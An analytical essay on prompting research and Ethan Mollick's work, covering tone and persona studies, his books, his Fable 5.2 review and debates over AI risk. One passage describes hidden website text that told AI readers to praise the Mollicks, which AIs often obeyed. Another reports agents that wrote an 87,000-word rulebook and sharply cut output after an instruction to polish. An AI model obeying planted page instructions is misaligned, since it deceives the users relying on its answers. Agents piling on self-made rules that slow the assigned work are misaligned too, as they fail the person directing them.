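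### Rude prompts in other studies

Other researchers have reported that tone matters, though they disagree about which tone is best. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history. They wrote each question in five tones and ran each version ten times. The very polite versions opened with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with phrases such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

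ChatGPT-4o answered 82.2 percent of the questions correctly on average with neutral wording, 80.8 percent with very polite prompts and 84.8 percent with very rude ones. Accuracy rose with every step towards rudeness, and eight of the ten comparisons between tones were statistically significant. But the full range is only four percentage points, or two questions on the 50-question test. The significance tests compared repeated runs of the same 50 questions, so they are good evidence that ChatGPT-4o would again do slightly better on those questions with rude prompts, but poor evidence about how it would do on others. Meincke and colleagues' results show that a few questions that are sensitive to wording could easily produce a gap of this size.

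Another reason for doubt is that ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answer key, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. Every prompt, including the rudest, also contained the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question," so Dobariya and Kumar were testing insults added to a polite request. They call their experiments preliminary and do not recommend being rude to chatbots.

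An earlier study by Yin and colleagues (2024) suggested the opposite for older models. Dobariya and Kumar report that the rudest prompts in that study, one of which called the model a "scumbag", led GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to make more mistakes. GPT-4 showed no clear trend across eight levels of politeness. Its lowest score (73.9 percent) came at the third-rudest level and its highest (79.1 percent) at the fourth-rudest, while its scores for the rudest and politest prompts were less than a point apart. If politeness itself were causing the differences in accuracy, two neighbouring levels would be unlikely to produce the highest and lowest scores.

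Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may affect answers mainly by changing a prompt's length and how familiar its wording is, since a model may do better with wording that resembles the text it learned from. They add that tone may not affect the answers of more advanced models. That would fit the differences between the older and newer models in these studies, but neither team designed its experiment to test it.

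### Why the labs still give models a role

The labs' own prompts seem to go against this research. The advice in their *Prompt Library*, a free collection of prompts by the Mollicks, includes adding personas as context and giving the model step-by-step instructions. A diagram of the labs' AI tutor prompt begins with a section on the model's role. Yet the fourth report found that expert personas don't reliably improve accuracy, and the second found little benefit in asking a reasoning model to think step by step.

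Most of the conflict disappears when the aims are considered separately. The fourth report tested whether a persona makes a model more likely to answer a multiple-choice exam question correctly. The classroom prompts are meant to control how a model behaves over a whole conversation. For example, a tutor should ask questions and hold back the solution, and an investor should be hard to impress. A character who needs a student to explain something is supposed to know less than the model does, so the drop in accuracy that came with childlike personas could be useful there.

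The two uses of "step by step" also differ. In a chain-of-thought prompt, the user asks the model to reason before answering but doesn't specify what to do. The library's advice is to list the actual steps, which a model can't guess however well it reasons. For example, the user might tell the model to ask the student what they already know, wait for a reply and then give one hint.

The labs haven't shown in these reports that the role itself helps. A good tutor prompt names a role and then gives detailed instructions, and the instructions alone might be enough. After the persona study, the labs advised concentrating on instructions for the task and worrying less about assigning a persona. Researchers could test whether roles help with conduct by running the same tutoring prompt with and without its opening description and having teachers judge the conversations without knowing which was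 which. The library describes its prompts as "evidence-based", but the exam results are not evidence for this use of roles.

The library's advice on testing fits the reports better. Wharton Generative AI Labs tell users to run a prompt several times and try it on different models, much as the Mollicks told teachers in 2024. The labs also warn that the same model may respond differently to the same prompt over time.

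Testing a prompt several times may not be enough. A prompt that goes wrong one time in ten has a 59 percent chance of passing five trials in a row, and a teacher would need 29 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail at least once. Even a perfect score over 100 runs doesn't guarantee reliability, because a model that fails three times in 100 on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of achieving it.

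### Questions without an answer key

Meincke and colleagues chose GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for the first report because they were popular, and noted that more advanced models already existed. They wanted to study how much one model's answers vary, and expected stronger models to score much higher. A phrase that changes a model's answer to a question when its answers already vary may have no effect on a model that answers the same way nearly every time. The large swings on single questions could therefore shrink as models improve, or they could shift to harder questions, where newer models' answers still vary. Tests on models from 2024 can't show which will happen.

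Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what people want from a prompt. A request for a shorter memo, a warmer letter or a plan that fits a small budget can succeed without making the model better at answering physics questions. The phrases that failed in the four reports added no information about the task, so nothing in those reports suggests that users should stop explaining what they want.

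Some questions, such as what to buy, have no answer key. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations from AI systems, found that the products, the sources and the firmness of the advice varied between systems and when the auditors asked again. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79 percent of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A shopper who asks ChatGPT once may therefore get a confident recommendation that it would not repeat if asked again. Like the labs, the audit recommends asking a system many times before judging it.

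Researchers usually test models through an API, the connection that programmers use, and the auditors warn that the results may not hold for the app that ordinary people use. This warning applies to the labs' method too. The app may have different hidden instructions, settings or search tools. Search can add far more text than the user typed. In the audit, web search through ChatGPT's API returned an average of about 37 pages per request, and only about three of them appeared in the citations. The user's wording may be a small part of what shapes such an answer, and the user can't see most of the rest.

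## What does Ethan Mollick argue in public, and what do his critics answer?

More people probably know Mollick from his books and his newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, than from the labs' experiments. In June 2026, the newsletter directory Sidestack listed it with more than 300,000 free subscribers and more than 1,000 paying ones. A paid subscription is $100 a year and includes nothing extra. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, Mollick promises a "research-based view" of AI and says he writes every post himself, asking AI for comments only once he has a full draft.

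Ethan Mollick's first book on AI, *Co-Intelligence*, came out in April 2024. It became a New York Times bestseller and has appeared in more than 25 languages, according to Mollick (2026), in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*. His second, *Co-Existence*, came out on 20 October 2026 and spent its first two weeks on the New York Times bestseller list.

Ethan Mollick also advises government and business leaders. According to Analytics at Wharton, the headline of a 2024 Wall Street Journal profile listed the White House, JPMorgan and Google among those he advised. He was meeting leaders of major companies two to four times a week and did not charge them, according to Philadelphia Today's summary of the profile (2024).

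### From chatbots to agents

*Co-Intelligence* offers four rules for working with a language model: always invite AI to the table, be the human in the loop, treat AI like a person (but tell it what kind of person it is), and assume that this is the worst AI you will ever use. The fourth rule has held up best. The third looks weaker since the labs' own study of persona prompts, at least as a way to make answers more accurate. In 2024 Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that people should use AI for everything to find out what it does well.

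The book describes two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" keeps some parts of a job and gives the others to the AI. A "cyborg" passes the work back and forth with the AI until their contributions blend. Both keep a person involved at every stage, and Mollick saw early that this might not last. In an interview that looked ahead to 2025, Masters of Scale's *Your ‘AI crisis’ is totally normal but you’ll be fine*, he called co-intelligence "a limited paradigm" because an agent doesn't need a request for each action.

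By June 2026, Ethan Mollick was writing about the end of co-intelligence. The first real coding agents had arrived in late 2025, and he cited an Anthropic report that AI now wrote 80 percent of the company's code and that each developer was shipping eight times as much. A reader with software experience replied under the post that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity unless someone has reviewed the code and cut the bloat. This is a good objection, but it casts doubt on the size of the change more than on whether a change occurred.

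In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, published the day *Co-Existence* came out, Mollick (2026) described a third way of working that he had added in that book. A "conjurer" gives agents a whole task and evaluates what comes back. He needed it because a person "can only be in so many loops at once". He calls this the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that it means losing control over how the AI gets its results.

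The post was itself an example, since Mollick gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of sentences of suggestions and its agents did the research, charts and citations in minutes. Claude also corrected his arithmetic (he had planned to write "28 months"). One chart uses the evaluator METR's estimates of the longest task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete from a single prompt at least half the time. That length rose from four minutes to 17 hours by April 2026, which is eight doublings, before METR said its methods could no longer measure it accurately. Another chart shows that the cost of one correct answer on GPQA, the kind of science exam the labs used in their prompting tests, fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

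Arnold (2026), in *Mollik’s centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)*, found the three categories useful for sorting her own work as an educator. She has AI summarise the week's circulars, but would never let it read her interview data or do the first round of coding, because she needs to know the data herself. She might work with AI later, when refining the codes.

Mollick had addressed the same problem of what to keep in *Choosing to Stay Human* (May 2026). He considers agents great for getting things done but bad for learning, because they are designed to remove effort. He borrows the term "cognitive surrender" from Wharton colleagues who found that people stopped thinking about a problem and accepted the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The brand case from the consulting experiment now worries him for a different reason. AI "just solves that problem" today, he writes, so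 the greater danger is that consultants will never learn to be good at their work, rather than that they will get a wrong answer.

Mollick doesn't object to all surrender, and is happy that his children didn't have to learn cursive. He advises people to choose deliberately what to surrender. He wrote every chapter draft of *Co-Existence* himself, then had AI readers comment and several models check the facts. He thinks this process improved the book, but also that he may have resolved some intellectual struggles too quickly. He let Claude build the book's website with far less supervision.

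In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) argues that people working with AI agents should bring deep knowledge of one field, wide knowledge of others, taste, and agency. This advice suits people in mid-career best. An experienced accountant can send out agents and see at a glance that a spreadsheet is wrong, but she learned to do that by preparing spreadsheets herself. If trainees start by directing agents, it isn't clear how they will learn to spot such errors. Mollick sees the problem, but his remedy depends mostly on individual restraint, and he concedes that commercial pressure works against it.

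### "Jagged AGI" and the hands-on review

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. In an April 2025 passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, Mollick suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could count as "Jagged AGI". He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable in others that it often took an expert to know where to trust them.

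He returned to the phrase on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defined AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs. By this standard he found Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He judged that its remaining gaps were lapses of taste and judgement, no longer simple errors or invented facts.

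His evidence was a series of trials:

- He asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. It read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try.
- He asked for a business that would make $20,000 in a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service to tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments for the first issues.
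- He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each fault within minutes of hearing about it, but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) describes another trial, in which Fable ran a team of agents building 3D worlds. The agents made 328 worlds in two days, of uneven quality. Mollick told them to stop adding worlds and polish the ones they had. Within days, the number of new worlds had dropped from hundreds a day to about a dozen, and he found that the agents had created a bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook.

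Trials like these are good evidence that a model can do something, since one success shows that, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds. Mollick picks the tasks, usually runs them once, and judges the results himself, knowing which model produced them. The newsletter trials lack the repeated runs of the labs' prompting studies and the blind marking of the Procter & Gamble experiment.

The business trial shows how much this matters. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had written the plan. But he stopped the trial before Fable could run the business, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. So he learned that Fable can write a good plan, but not whether it can make $20,000. Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20 to 40 percent.

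The label also can't show how much models have changed, because Mollick has now applied it to models with very different abilities, released about a year and a half apart. It doesn't show how large the gaps are either, which the Remote Labor Index is meant to measure.

Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, urged AI sceptics in particular to read Mollick's review and found it convincing, assuming Mollick was honest, which Downes thought fair. He couldn't check the results because using Fable for more than a few minutes cost more than he could afford. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, tried one of the prompts on a $20-a-month plan. In about 15 minutes, Fable built him a web page that turns a sentence into DNA, breaks it into fragments and reassembles it. So readers can repeat the small trials cheaply, though probably not the ones with teams of agents.

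Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also admired the model but thought it would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. A review made up of hard, showy projects won't show that, and most subscribers need to know it before they pay for an upgrade.

### Is doom "stealing all the attention"?

Mollick has long thought that people worry about AI in the wrong proportions. *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in *Living and working with AI* (2024), warns of "many small catastrophes" where others fear one giant one. In November 2026, he told Axios that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he had a thousand other worries about things that were already going to happen (Mills, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, 2026). He said that AI will affect jobs, so governments need policies that encourage augmentation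 over automation, and that it is damaging schools but could become a universal tutor. He argued that if the panic is all about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried people more to begin with. This is fairly strong evidence against Mollick's claim as it applies to public opinion. It doesn't settle whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns in legislatures or newspapers, where time and space are limited.

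Researchers who put extinction first make a more basic objection. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose precisely what goals the systems acquire. They expect a system much more capable than people to pursue those goals at humanity's expense, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. A country can reverse a bad school policy, and it can compensate workers late, if badly. Extinction is permanent, so even a modest probability of it is a reason to give it more attention than more certain harms.

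Mollick's own writing gives this argument some support. He reports that abilities have doubled repeatedly and that he no longer knows exactly how his agents get their results. But a person who doesn't know how an agent made a chart may still be able to stop it, and Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises about what goals such systems will have and whether people could correct them in time. Mollick doesn't address those premises in the Axios interview. In *The Overhang* he writes that he doesn't think the worriers are wrong, only that a sole focus on future systems ignores what present ones can already do. This claim is weaker than the one about stolen attention and easier to defend.

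Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Like Mollick, they call AI transformative, expect rapid gains, and see a wide gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. But Mollick mostly treats the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it as an opportunity for individuals and firms. Kapoor and colleagues expect slow human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects, and they want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Resilience helps against both large and small disasters, so people can support this programme without agreeing on which deserves more attention.

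On jobs, the Axios interviewer pointed out to Mollick that the chief executives deciding how to use AI are under pressure for profits. He answered that most of those he talks to don't want pure automation, because a company doesn't gain an advantage by firing everyone. But executives who seek out a professor known for favouring augmentation may not be typical, and even sincere ones may change their minds when a competitor cuts its costs. He didn't say in the interview which policies would lead companies to choose augmentation over automation.

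### Objections from writers and teachers

Reviewers of *Co-Intelligence* have mostly been friendly. In *Book review of "Co-Intelligence"*, Johnson (2025) liked the book's common sense, which he attributed to Mollick's daily use of AI. A reviewer on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk, enjoyed it but had hoped for more. According to that review, *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick*, the book only briefly discusses its four possible futures, at the very end: no further growth in AI, slow growth, exponential growth, and a "machine god" that ends human dominance. That brief treatment is a serious shortcoming for readers who think the last one likely.

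The sharper criticism concerns positions Mollick shares with others. John Warner, a longtime teacher of writing, argues in *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing* that writing is an inherently human activity and remains so even if a machine can simulate it. A sceptical essay in The Hedgehog Review (2025) used Mollick's vocabulary to criticise a book on AI in schools by Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy. The reviewer ran a bland passage through a detector, which rated it entirely AI-generated, and offered it as a sample of what Mollick's "centaurs" write. Detectors make mistakes, but the complaint about the prose does not depend on the result.

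Mollick now agrees with much of this. In *Choosing to Stay Human*, he calls AI-written posts "meaning-shaped attention vampires" and says that his own style took years of annoying work that a beginner could now skip. He had already predicted in 2024, in *AI's ability to write for us*, an extract from *Co-Intelligence*, that a button for drafting any document would cause a crisis of meaning at work. But he disagrees with Warner on the principle. He thinks a polished email no more needs to come from a human mind than a column of arithmetic does, and that AI can help people who struggle to communicate.

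One critic of AI in education is Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, an organisation that promotes understanding of how minds and AI work. In *Episode 300 Navigating AI and Human Cognition with Benjamin Riley*, he argues that chatbots are poor tutors because learning takes effort and chatbots save effort. In *Generative AI in Education*, he urges schools to slow down before they adopt the technology widely.

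Mollick accepts the premise and cites the high school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues in support. But he contrasts that trial with a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools, with close to a thousand students. Students whose AI tutor personalised their sequence of problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. Mollick writes that by some estimates this equals six to nine months of schooling.

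The conversion makes a modest effect sound large, since 0.15 standard deviations would lift an average student above only about 56 percent of the comparison group. The result is also less direct evidence against Riley's view than it seems. The software that helped in Taipei picked the next problem and left students to solve it, which is compatible with his view that learning takes effort. Mollick admits that the learning modes in today's chatbots help only students who want to learn and won't stop anyone from cheating.

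### How independent is he?

In his introduction to a live conversation, *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that Mollick evaluates new models independently and that no AI company funds him. Topol thought this made Mollick rare among experts. A host's introduction doesn't verify these claims, but they are consistent with the report that Mollick advises companies without charge.

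Early access can tie a reviewer to a company, as money can. Mollick used Fable 5.2 before the public could and published his verdict on the day of its release, when few readers had another account to compare it with. Anthropic decides who gets that access, so a reviewer who relies on it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody ever mentions it. Mollick discloses the access in the first sentence of his review proper, and he reports failures that a promotional piece would have left out, including the joyless course and the abandoned business.

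The labs have closer links to Google and OpenAI than to Anthropic. Wharton made an online course with OpenAI, and three of the senior fellows listed by Wharton Generative AI Labs have worked for one or both companies. Logan Kilpatrick led developer relations at OpenAI and now works at Google. Sherry Lachman was OpenAI's head of social impact. Dan Shapiro, who co-wrote the prompting reports, ran a Google subsidiary after Google bought his company. Such people know things that outsiders don't, and none of this shows that the labs have distorted a result, but because of these links, describing the labs as "not funded" assures readers of less than calling them "independent" would.

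Mollick has also disclosed that his old website contained an instruction, in text the same colour as the background, telling any AI that read it to say that AIs everywhere greatly respect the Mollicks' work. For a while, AIs often complied. He later decided that such tricks felt exploitative, and *Co-Existence* has an openly labelled page for AI agents instead. He dropped that page's original line, "Buy your human this book", after GPT-5.5 warned that stronger agents might treat it as an untrusted instruction.

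A stronger safeguard for the reviews would be to choose a fixed set of tasks before each new model arrives, run each task several times, and have other people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Mollick already has one fixed task for image and video tools. For several years, he has asked them for an otter using wifi on an airplane.
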